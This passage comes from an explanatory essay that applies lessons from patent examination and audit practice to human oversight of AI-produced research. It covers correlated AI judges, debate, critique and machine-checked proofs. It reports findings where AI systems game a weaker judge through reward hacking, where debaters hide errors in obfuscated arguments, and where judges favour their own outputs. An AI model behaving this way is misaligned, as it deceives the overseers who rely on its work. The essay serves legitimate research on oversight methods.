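Rewards are the better choice if outsiders can tell which results look suspicious, because they will then concentrate on those. But their findings will be a poor guide to the overall error rate because the results they check, like the patents that end up in lawsuits, aren't a random sample. Paying people to examine a random sample would give a much better estimate. A developer probably needs both.

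The developer shouldn't decide by itself whether a challenger has earned the reward, because refusing would save it money and embarrassment. An outside panel could hold the funds and decide.

### How long acceptance stays provisional

Opponents have nine months after grant to oppose a European patent, whereas challengers can usually attack a US or German patent throughout its life. A deadline gives owners more certainty, but it can pass before anyone has a reason to examine the patent. For an AI result, the amount of scrutiny it has received is a better guide to whether it is settled than the number of months since it was accepted.

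Suppose 20 percent of newly accepted results are flawed, and a serious challenge finds an existing flaw 75 percent of the time and never overturns a sound result. If a challenge finds no flaw, the chance that the result is flawed drops to about 6 percent, and if a second, independent challenge also finds none, it drops to 1.5 percent. If nobody examines the result for nine months, the chance is still 20 percent.

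A developer could therefore treat a result as provisional until it has survived a set number of serious challenges, and require more challenges for riskier uses. As with repeated searches, each challenge should rely on different evidence.

A result that passes should stay open to new evidence, since a decisive document can turn up years later. The developer needs a record of every model, experiment and paper that relied on each result to make late reversals practical. Otherwise it may withdraw a flawed result and leave everything built on it in use.

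Reversals can also improve later reviews. Squires and Duffy report that the US office has given over 4,200 hours of training to pass on what its judges learn from challenged patents, and that 86 percent of participants say it helps in their daily work. That is encouraging, but participants' opinions don't show that examiners now make fewer mistakes. Introducing the training in stages, as suggested earlier for extra review time, would be a better test of whether they do.

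## Checking the reviewers with second opinions and audits

Reopening an accepted result can correct one decision, but an overseer also needs to know how reliable its reviewers are in general. Patent records help measure reliability because the US office spreads similar applications among many examiners, and inventors often ask several countries' offices to judge the same invention.

### How much depends on the examiner

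For *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (2003), Cockburn, Kortum and Stern interviewed about 20 current or former examiners and as many patent attorneys. One interviewee said that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners". To test this, the researchers took 182 patents whose validity the Federal Circuit had ruled on and collected the other patents that the same examiners had issued. Who examined a patent explained a significant part of the differences in how long approval took and how often later patents cited it, even within the same technology and year.

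Cockburn and colleagues found that the appeals court was more likely to invalidate a patent if its examiner's patents tended to attract many citations. Such examiners may allow broader claims, or they may work in busy fields. The study found no sign that an examiner's experience or workload affected validity. But its sample was only 182 patents, and most disputes end before they reach an appeals court, so there could still be an effect.

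In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) avoided the courts' selection effect by following nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001. Examiners with at least eight years of experience had a grant rate 11 percentage points higher than examiners with a year or less. Their patents were also 13 percentage points more likely to have been granted without any rejection, and they cited fewer earlier patents. Supervisors mostly said they assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, so the experienced examiners probably weren't getting easier cases.

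We can't tell from these differences alone which group was right, but 2,761 of the inventors had also applied to the European Patent Office. US examiners were about equally likely to grant the patents that office had granted, whatever their experience, but experienced examiners were more likely to grant the ones it had refused. Unless the European decisions are a poor guide, experienced examiners were making more false grants, rather than newcomers making more false rejections. Experience itself may not be the cause, since examiners with more years usually have higher grades and therefore less time per application.

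Examiners also seem to keep habits from their first years. In *Patent Office Cohorts* (2016), Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners by hiring year, using 1.4 million applications. Examiners hired in 1993 granted 84 percent of the applications they decided from 2002 to 2012, and those hired in 2008 granted 46 percent. Most of this gap disappears after accounting for technology, experience, grade and the year of the decision, but the grant rate for examiners hired in 1993 is still about 11 percentage points higher than for those hired in the late 2000s.

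The 1990s hires had joined an office that encouraged grants. When the office became stricter around 2004, the older examiners' grant rates fell too, but stayed above those of new colleagues. People hired in different years may differ in other ways, but the timing is consistent with a lasting effect of early training. An AI developer that tightens its standard should check whether its long-serving reviewers are applying the new one.

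Allowance rates can vary widely even within one field. The counts in IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) imply that ten art units handling business methods allowed between 4 and 42 percent of the applications they finished. Some of that variation may come from differences in the applications, since each unit had its own specialty.

A developer can rule out this explanation by assigning outputs to reviewers at random. Each reviewer must judge many outputs, because chance alone produces large differences when samples are small. If two equally strict reviewers each judge 50 outputs and accept 30 percent on average, their acceptance rates will still differ by 18 points or more about one time in 20.

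### The same invention in five offices

*Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) studied 408,133 inventions that at least two of the world's five largest patent offices had judged. The offices reached conflicting decisions on 31 percent of them.

Two offices can disagree because one has a higher standard or because one has made a mistake. To separate these causes, the study assumes that each invention has a hidden level of merit and each office has its own threshold. An office grants a patent if the merit exceeds the threshold, after some adjustments and a random error. A mistake is a decision that goes against the office's own threshold. By this measure, about two-thirds of the conflicts came from different standards. The table shows the results for three of the offices, as percentages of the patents each granted.

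| Office | Refused by another office | Because the other office was stricter | Because this office made a mistake | Because the other office made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.2 | 19.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Europe | 21.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Japan | 13.9 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

The US figure of 1.2 percent doesn't mean that nearly all US patents are valid. The study infers each office's threshold from its own decisions, so an office that granted everything would have a false-grant rate of zero. The method also detects mistakes only when offices disagree. If every office overlooked the same tackle catalog, they would all grant the lure patent, and the study would count every decision as correct.

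A single senior examiner can grant a US patent, whereas the European Patent Convention makes a division of three examiners at the European Patent Office responsible for each decision. In practice, one of the three normally handles the application until the decision, so the other two don't repeat all the work.

It isn't clear how much the two extra examiners help. The study classifies about 92 percent of European decisions and 94 percent of US decisions as consistent with each office's own standard. This shows no European advantage, but it is a poor test because the European threshold is higher and probably has more inventions close to it, where any reviewer would be less consistent. A better test would give the same European applications to single examiners and to full divisions.

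### The second pair of eyes

In 2000 the USPTO began to require a second reviewer, or "second pair of eyes," before an examiner could allow a business-method patent. Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the "Second Pair of Eyes" practice* reports that the office extended the reviews to all technologies in May 2005, and that the share of allowances with errors fell from 5.3 percent in fiscal year 2004 to 4.6 percent in 2005. According to Frakes and Wasserman, the office stopped requiring second reviews around the start of 2010.

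The fall in errors is weak evidence that the reviews worked. Fiscal year 2005 ended in September, so the expanded program was in force for less than half of it, and the office had started other quality programs at about the same time. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that the program's data aren't public, so outsiders can't check the figures.

A more basic problem is that the second examiner looked only at applications the first one wanted to allow, so an examiner could avoid the extra scrutiny by rejecting an application. The president of the examiners' union said that his colleagues "started becoming fearful of allowing" applications, and by 2007 the office's grant rate had fallen to 44 percent. In 2009 a new director, David Kappos, told examiners that "patent quality does not equal rejection". The error rate for allowances couldn't show whether examiners were refusing good applications,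 because it covered only the applications they had allowed.

Closer review can also change behavior only while it lasts. Before examiners can sign decisions alone, they go through a nearly two-year program in which reviewers check a large share of their work, and they are not promoted if they make too many errors. Patent Progress' *Further Evidence That Examiners Can Be Incentivized To Improve Patent Quality* (2018) summarizes former examiners Eric Blatt and Lian Huang's study of the program. Allowances fell from about 32.5 percent of decisions to 27.5 percent during the program, then rose again when it ended.

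Patent Progress, a blog by a technology trade association's patent counsel, treats the fall as an improvement in quality. That may be right, but the study counted allowances and did not measure whether decisions were correct. The fall is better evidence that people work differently when they know someone is checking. If examiners know an audit is coming, it will therefore reveal little about their ordinary work.

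### When another reviewer helps

Adding a reviewer helps only if the new reviewer makes different mistakes. Suppose that *n* reviewers are equally accurate, and that the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they always make the same ones. The group's average is then as precise as the average of this many independent reviewers:

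effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each reviewer's error has variance σ², the average of *n* errors with pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers count as 1.5 independent ones, ten count as about 1.8, and adding more can never bring the total above 2. With a correlation of 0.1, three reviewers count as 2.5. An overseer with three similar reviewers would therefore gain more by making them less alike than by adding seven more of the same kind.

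The benefit also depends on how the overseer combines the verdicts. Suppose half of 100 outputs are flawed, and each reviewer wrongly accepts 20 percent of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. If a reviewer makes an error with probability *p*, the chance that two reviewers both make it on the same output is p² + ρp(1 − p). The table compares three rules and assumes that the careful third reviewer in the last one is always right.

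| Rule | Flawed accepted, independent errors | Good rejected, independent errors | Flawed accepted, correlation 0.5 | Good rejected, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Both reviewers must accept | 2 | 9.5 | 6 | 7.25 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.75 |

Requiring both reviewers to accept, as in the US program, reduces false grants but increases false rejections. Sending disagreements to a third reviewer reduces both, but adds work. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the third reviewer would have to examine 25 of the 100 outputs. If their errors are correlated, there are only 12.5 disagreements on average, but in many of the cases the third reviewer no longer sees, both reviewers have made the same mistake.

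Some of the correlation between reviewers' errors is avoidable. A second reviewer who reads the first one's verdict may defer to it, and one who works from the same search results can't find a document the search missed. Second reviewers should work without seeing the first review, and do their own search when novelty is in doubt. Choosing reviewers with different training may also help, since examiners hired in the same period seem to have similar levels of leniency.

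### Panels of AI judges

A developer can run ten AI judges for much less than the cost of ten experts, but the judges' agreement is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on about 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones.

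All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. If the judges all gave the same wrong answer on each of those 51, their unanimous verdicts were wrong about 15 percent of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less correlation among ten openly available models choosing the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21 over 1,133 pairs, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. On one other dataset, models from the same family shared noticeably more errors, so mixing families may help. But using different families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors. Zhou's three judges from different families also made many of the same mistakes.

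Both studies used questions with answer keys, so the correlation could be higher or lower on new discoveries. A developer should measure the correlation on outputs similar to those it wants to judge.

AI judges may also show self-preference, rating their own outputs higher than equally good outputs from elsewhere. Zhou's model approved most of its own wrong answers, but other models accepted many of them too, so the cause could have been a general tendency to accept wrong answers rather than self-preference. A developer can separate self-preference from real differences in quality by having two models judge both their own and each other's work.

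For example, suppose model A gives its own outputs an average of 80 points and model B's outputs 65, while model B gives A's outputs 70 and its own 75. These scores are consistent with a real advantage of 5 points for A's outputs, plus a bias of 10 points in each judge toward its own work. The two models might instead favor different qualities in an output, so expert ratings of the same outputs would be a useful check. Until a developer has done such a test, it should avoid letting a model be the only judge of its own outputs.

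### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

Even an unbiased panel is of little use if its members can't do the task. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used a benchmark called TASTE to test whether models can judge AI safety research. For each pair of research proposals, a model predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. These researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence.

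Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing and an estimated 77 percent for a human expert.

These scores are imprecise because they come from only 92 pairs. The 95 percent margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 10 points in each direction, so the model may have been no better than guessing. The answer key also consists of the experts' opinions. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which produced better research, and a model could disagree with the experts and be right.

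Still, the result gives developers no reason to let such a model choose between safety proposals on its own. Relying on a single human expert is also risky, because one would disagree with the answer key nearly a quarter of the time, even after discussion and on pairs chosen for confidence.

### How the patent office's quality figures mislead

The USPTO's reviewers audit about 12,000 office actions a year, roughly 1 percent of them. In fiscal year 2023, between 92 and 98 percent of decisions met each of four legal requirements, but only 84 percent met all four, according to GAO. The overall figure is lower because different decisions fail different requirements. For example, if 95 percent of decisions met each requirement and the failures were independent, only about 81 percent would meet all four. The office's annual performance report gives only the separate figures, so readers have to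 download the data to find the combined one.

Even 84 percent may be too high. A patent office study found that challengers who attack patents before the appeal board mostly rely on documents the examiner hadn't seen. An auditor who checks an examiner's reasoning without searching again would miss the same documents.

The figures for individual examiners are much less reliable. Supervisors are supposed to review at least eight office actions a year for each examiner. Supervisors can choose which actions to review, and one examiner told GAO that their supervisor let examiners choose their own. Supervisors can also treat an error as an occasion for coaching and leave it out of the examiner's error rate.

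The office then divides the errors by all the office actions the examiner wrote that year, including the ones nobody reviewed. An examiner writes about 140 on average. If all eight reviewed actions contain clear errors, the official error rate is 8/140, or 5.7 percent, and the examiner passes because the limit is 6.49 percent. To fail, the examiner would need clear errors in ten reviewed actions, and fewer than a fifth of examiners have that many reviewed. In fiscal year 2023, about 84 percent of examiners received one of the top two ratings for quality.

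The error rate should be the number of errors divided by the number of actions reviewed, which in this case is 100 percent. Patent Progress described the same mistake in 2018. An examiner with errors in all four reviewed decisions would still earn a "commendable" rating, because the office divided the errors by the 73 decisions an average examiner made.

From fiscal year 2021 to May 2024, the office's quality managers reversed the results of 41 completed audits, changing 39 from an error to no error. The formal record contained no reason for 30 of the 41 changes. The managers' bonuses depend partly on these quality figures.

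The reversals hardly affect the published rates, since the office completed about 44,000 audits in that period. The larger problem is that the office rarely rechecks audits that found nothing wrong, which make up more than 80 percent of the total. GAO found several causes. Auditors generally can't raise a new objection once they have shared a review, the office's statistical checks detect unusually strict auditors better than unusually lenient ones, and technology centers have little reason to report an error that would lower their own scores. Some of these audits must have missed errors, but nobody knows how many.

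### Errors that nobody corrects

Finding an error is useful only if someone corrects it. For a 2025 report on the patent office's quality reviews, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General checked 65 office actions in which the patent office's own auditors had found errors. Supervisors had failed to correct 23 of them (35.4 percent). All 65 concerned continuing applications, which build on an earlier application by the same inventor, so the rate for other applications may differ.

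In ten of the office actions with uncorrected errors, the office issued a patent although its own auditors had found that the examiner should have rejected a claim. In 15, the examiner had made an unjustified rejection, which may have led the applicant to pay for a reply or give up part of the claim. Some office actions contained both kinds of error. Technology centers said that applicants' later changes had resolved some of the errors. But the centers had agreed with the auditors on eight of the 11 office actions that broke one of the four main requirements, and still had not corrected them.

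For 51 of the 65 errors, the centers also had no evidence that a supervisor had discussed the error with the examiner. Supervisors may have discussed some of them without keeping a record. But an examiner who was never told about an error could have kept repeating it for years.

Correcting an examiner's mistake can change the resulting patent. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* (2025) describes a separate review of patents that the office was about to grant. In some, the examiner should have objected that the applicant already had a patent on much the same invention. About 60 percent of these cases led the applicant to file a terminal disclaimer, which gives up any protection after the earlier patent expires, and about 30 percent led to an amendment.

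### Designing a sound audit

An AI developer can avoid most of these problems by designing the audit before reviewing starts. Someone other than the reviewers and their managers should choose the decisions to audit, at random and after the reviewers have finished. The reviewers then can't take special care over the audited cases or choose their best work for the audit.

The developer should audit separate samples of acceptances and rejections. Suppose reviewers accept 300 outputs and reject 2,700. The developer audits 100 of each and finds 12 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections. If these rates hold for the rest, there are about 36 wrong acceptances and 108 wrong rejections in total. Rejections are wrong less often, but they account for three times as many errors, all of which an audit of acceptances alone would miss. The overall error rate is about 4.8 percent (144 of 3,000). Pooling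 the two samples would overstate it at 8 percent, because acceptances make up half of the audited cases but only a tenth of all decisions.

Auditors should judge each output again without knowing the original verdict. If they know it, they will probably ask whether it was defensible, which is an easier standard to meet than being right. When the auditor and the reviewer disagree, a third person should examine the case without knowing who gave which verdict, because the auditor may be wrong.

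The developer also needs to know how many errors its auditors miss. It can find out by planting cases with known answers, such as a proof with a deliberate gap or an old result in new wording, among the real ones. It should plant sound outputs too, or an auditor who objects to everything would get a perfect score. If auditors catch 60 percent of the planted flaws and find flaws in 3 percent of accepted outputs, the true share with flaws is probably closer to 5 percent, assuming no false alarms.

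Planted flaws may be easier to catch than natural ones, since someone had to think of them. Errors found in earlier outputs are more realistic, but they only work as a test if the auditors haven't heard of them. For research proposals, a developer could start from *SoundnessBench* (2026), in which Ho, Liu and colleagues collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals with reviewers' soundness scores. But these scores are opinions, and an AI judge may have seen the original papers in training. The developer must keep a list of the planted cases and remove them before anyone relies on them.

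An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen decisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*n*. With no errors in 100 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 decisions without an error.

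The approximation is too rough for very small samples, but the exact calculation for eight reviews that find no errors gives an upper limit of 31 percent on the error rate. The patent office's eight reviews per examiner would therefore reveal little about a good examiner, even if the office chose the cases at random and divided by the right number. An overseer with few audits per reviewer should use them mainly to estimate the whole team's error rate, and audit individuals more heavily when something looks wrong.

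The limit also assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they catch only 60 percent, the limit rises to 3/(0.6 × *n*), or 5/*n*, so the developer would need 500 decisions with no errors found, instead of 300, to show that the error rate is below 1 percent.

The developer should record every change to an audit result and the reason for it. If it rechecks audits that found an error, it should also recheck a random sample of those that found none. It should keep each confirmed error open until someone has corrected the decision and told the reviewer. It should publish the share of confirmed errors that remain uncorrected alongside the error rate.

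## Using debate, critique and machine checking to assist the overseer

Audits can reveal how often reviewers are wrong, but they don't make a difficult output easier to judge. An overseer can get help judging it by having AI systems debate it, asking one to criticize it, splitting the question into smaller ones, or checking the result by computer or experiment.

### Two advocates and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The winner gets the reward, so training pushes both systems toward whatever convinces the judge. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie, in which case the best way to win is to tell the truth.

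The judge doesn't have to follow every possible line of argument. Suppose two chess players disagree about whether White can force a win from a position. A spectator who can't analyze the position can watch them play it out, and if both play perfectly, the result settles the question. Irving and colleagues made this point using complexity theory. A judge with limited time who hears only one side can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

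"AI safety via debate" reports a very simple first experiment, in which a program had to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. The program was right 59.4 percent of the time on its own, and 88.9 percent of the time when two agents competed to convince it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between language models. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

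| Judge | Sees only the question | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in an ordinary review, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. An overseer who questions only the system that produced an output is therefore using the weaker of the two arrangements.

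Debate helped less when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the methods on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but on tasks without hidden text it was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the models could choose their own answers, judges believed a consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. They were much better at noticing when a debater had chosen the wrong answer.

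### What an opponent adds in a patent case

A contested patent case is also a debate. In an inter partes review, the challenger attacks the patent, the owner defends it and a panel of judges decides. Henkel and Zischka found that challengers in Germany often win because they bring documents the examiner hadn't considered. The AI experiments are consistent with this, since debate helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge hadn't read.

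A document showing that a result is old changes the outcome of a debate only if the opponent finds it and the judge recognizes why it matters. If the opponent finds it 70 percent of the time and the judge then recognizes its importance 60 percent of the time, the debate will expose 42 percent of old results. A perfect judge would raise this only to 70 percent.

Finding the document is much harder in practice than in the reading experiment, where the decisive passage was always somewhere in one short story. The earlier work behind an AI discovery could be in any of millions of papers, or might not exist. Two copies of the same model also have the same gaps in their knowledge, whereas a tackle company that the angler sues can hire its own search firm. An overseer should therefore give the opponent its own search tools and budget, and use software to check the opponent's quotations.

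Debate might not help with hindsight. An opponent who places the rattling-lure patent beside the night-float patent makes the combination look natural. The other debater can reply by describing the other ways to attract fish in the dark, as an inventor's lawyer would at trial. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the judgment fair again.

### Newer experiments and the problem of known answers

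Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They analyzed the decisions of 507 people, who each chose which of two statements was true and then chose again, in most cases after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

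Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50 percent. The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6 percent is not far above chance, and the margin of error is roughly 10 points because each of the study's five conditions had about 100 people.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, groups were right 65.3 percent of the time. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not help, so an overseer with several human judges should probably collect their votes separately.

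AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved, and one got much worse.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines whether debate still works when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. It uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9 percent of the time. Language models played four games in which one side oversees the other. The paper then estimates how well oversight would work against a model 400 points stronger if the overseer could use a chain of models, each checking a slightly stronger one.

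The estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other games, such as finding a backdoor hidden in code. The debate result is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half of the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so their rates are not directly comparable with debate's. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them.

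All of these experiments used questions with known answers. The ten developments in Carro and colleagues' study were unfamiliar to the participants, but the experimenters knew the facts and the debaters probably did too. A debater defending the truth could recall supporting evidence from its training data. With a new discovery, neither debater may know the answer, so the one on the correct side would have less of an advantage. Developers could test this by holding debates about results that will soon be known. For example, before a laboratory tries to make a predicted compound, two models could argue about whether it will form.

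### A single critic

A written critique takes less work than a full debate. One model gives an answer, another describes what is wrong with it, and the judge checks the objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles that software could grade. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and in some trials a second copy acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

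| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | –0.2 |

In the three pairings with large gains, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was present, mostly summarizing what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an opponent in a patent case has to meet the same two conditions. A developer can test for both on old outputs before relying on a critic.

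Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. That would help hurried patent examiners, who tend to grant patents they should reject. A critique would also give them a draft of the reasons they need for a rejection. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique gave most of the benefit.

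The critic in this experiment was free to agree with the answer. A critic that has to attack every output might cause more false rejections. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

Critics can also make a judge safer to use in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model both to solve math problems and to criticize solutions. A weaker, fixed judge decided whether each solution was correct. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted a solution, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The experimenters had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

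Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, even as the judge's approval rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the stability is more valuable because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

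In early trials, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for long texts, writing longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time. A 150-word limit prevented this but left little room for complicated objections. That could be a serious problem for an overseer of AI discoveries, since explaining how a proof depends on two earlier papers may take more than 150 words.

Even if training with debate works, a developer needs further evidence before trusting the resulting system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out four requirements for a safety case: the system must be good at debate, success at debate must make it mostly honest, it must remain honest in use, and the setting must be able to tolerate some errors. The math experiment tests only a small part of these requirements.

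### Splitting the judgment

An overseer who can't judge a whole output may be able to judge its parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, in which a person divides a hard task into pieces that each take a manageable amount of time. A related method, iterated amplification, combines the answers to easier questions and uses the result to train a model on the harder question. Both assume that the parts are easier to judge than the whole and that someone can put the answers back together correctly.

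A patent claim chart also splits a judgment into smaller questions, and experience with these charts suggests that putting the answers together is often the harder part. An examiner can easily confirm that every feature of the light-up lure is old, but still has to decide whether the combination was obvious. Knappich and colleagues' largest model also had trouble putting its answers together when it went through claims feature by feature.

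Debate can help identify which part of an output the judge should check. Suppose one system writes a large program and another claims it contains a bug. The first system defends the program, the second points to one function, and after a few more exchanges they disagree only about which version of a software library is installed. The judge can check that without reading the program.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of debate. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent can't tell which one is false, even if both debaters know that one of them must be. This had happened in earlier experiments without anyone planning it.

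Their solution changes what the opponent has to do. One system, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that part in the same way. If the prover can't identify a bad estimate, the estimator wins.

Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps and one hidden error. Under the older rules, an opponent who has to guess the faulty step has a 1 percent chance of being right. Under the new rules, the estimator can call each step 99 percent likely. If the steps are independent, these estimates imply a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that the whole argument is correct. A prover who doesn't know where the error is can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

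The estimator can defeat some correct arguments in the same way. If each step were 99.9 percent likely, the whole argument would have a 90 percent chance of being correct, so the verdict depends on differences too small for anyone to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest prover can win to stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the estimates change slightly. For example, suppose a claim holds if at least three of five independent tests succeed, and each has an 80 percent chance of success. Lowering each chance to 79 percent reduces the claim's probability only from 94 to 93 percent.

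These guarantees are mathematical, and the protocol still needs testing with real models. The theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later corrected it.

Splitting also works badly when the parts share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, worry about developers who combine many pieces of AI-written research into one argument that a new system is safe. According to a post on the paper, the pieces will often share assumptions, methods and training data. If the developer treats the pieces' errors as independent, the overall argument can be wrong even though no single piece is. Panels of similar AI judges have the same problem.

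### Letting a computer check the proof

Probability estimates work poorly for mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. But proofs are the easiest kind of argument to check by machine. If an AI system writes its proof in Lean, as Astra did, the overseer doesn't have to judge whether the steps are correct.

Machine checking can find errors that AI critics miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) is an algebra paper whose author used AI throughout the project. Several independent AI reviews found no gaps in two of its arguments. The author then asked GPT-5.6-Sol to translate the paper into Lean, which took eight continuous days. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps in both arguments, and the model repaired them.

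AI systems can now do this for other people's research too. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized two recent papers containing AI-assisted proofs of Erdős problems. It completed all seven target theorems, which cover four of the problems, and proved 258 lemmas and theorems in the process.

The formal statement that Lean checks may differ from the one the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A theorem about differences could therefore be true in Lean and false in the ordinary sense.

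AI reviewers can miss such mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of statistics, found three incorrect target statements that had survived several rounds of review by its AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and suggested increasingly drastic rewrites, until a person showed with counterexamples that the statements were false. Repeated failure was a useful warning here, but it would not have occurred if a mistake had made a statement easier to prove, so *AI4SLT* sensibly recommends that a person check every statement before the agent starts.

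A system can also satisfy a formal statement without answering the question. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) warns that Lean checks the proof of an answer, but not whether the system worked anything out. If asked how many primes there are below 1,000, a system might answer "the number of primes below 1,000". Lean could accept this as correct, although it only restates the question.

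The written proof may also differ from the one Lean checked. On October 6, 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that parts of OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, don't match their Lean versions. Such a mismatch doesn't make the Lean proof wrong. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that people will read the written version, and later AI systems will train on it. If it contains an error, people and AI systems could learn a false explanation of a true result.

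Comparing the Lean statement and its definitions with the theorem in the paper takes much less work than reading the whole proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis of another set of AI results, in which the statements a person had to check were a small fraction of the full proof. If other researchers want to use the written argument, someone also needs to compare it with the Lean proof.

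Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. It would accept a proof of Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be an old competition question, just as it would accept the construction of the non-sofic group. The overseer still has to search the literature and ask specialists.

### Patents on things nobody has built

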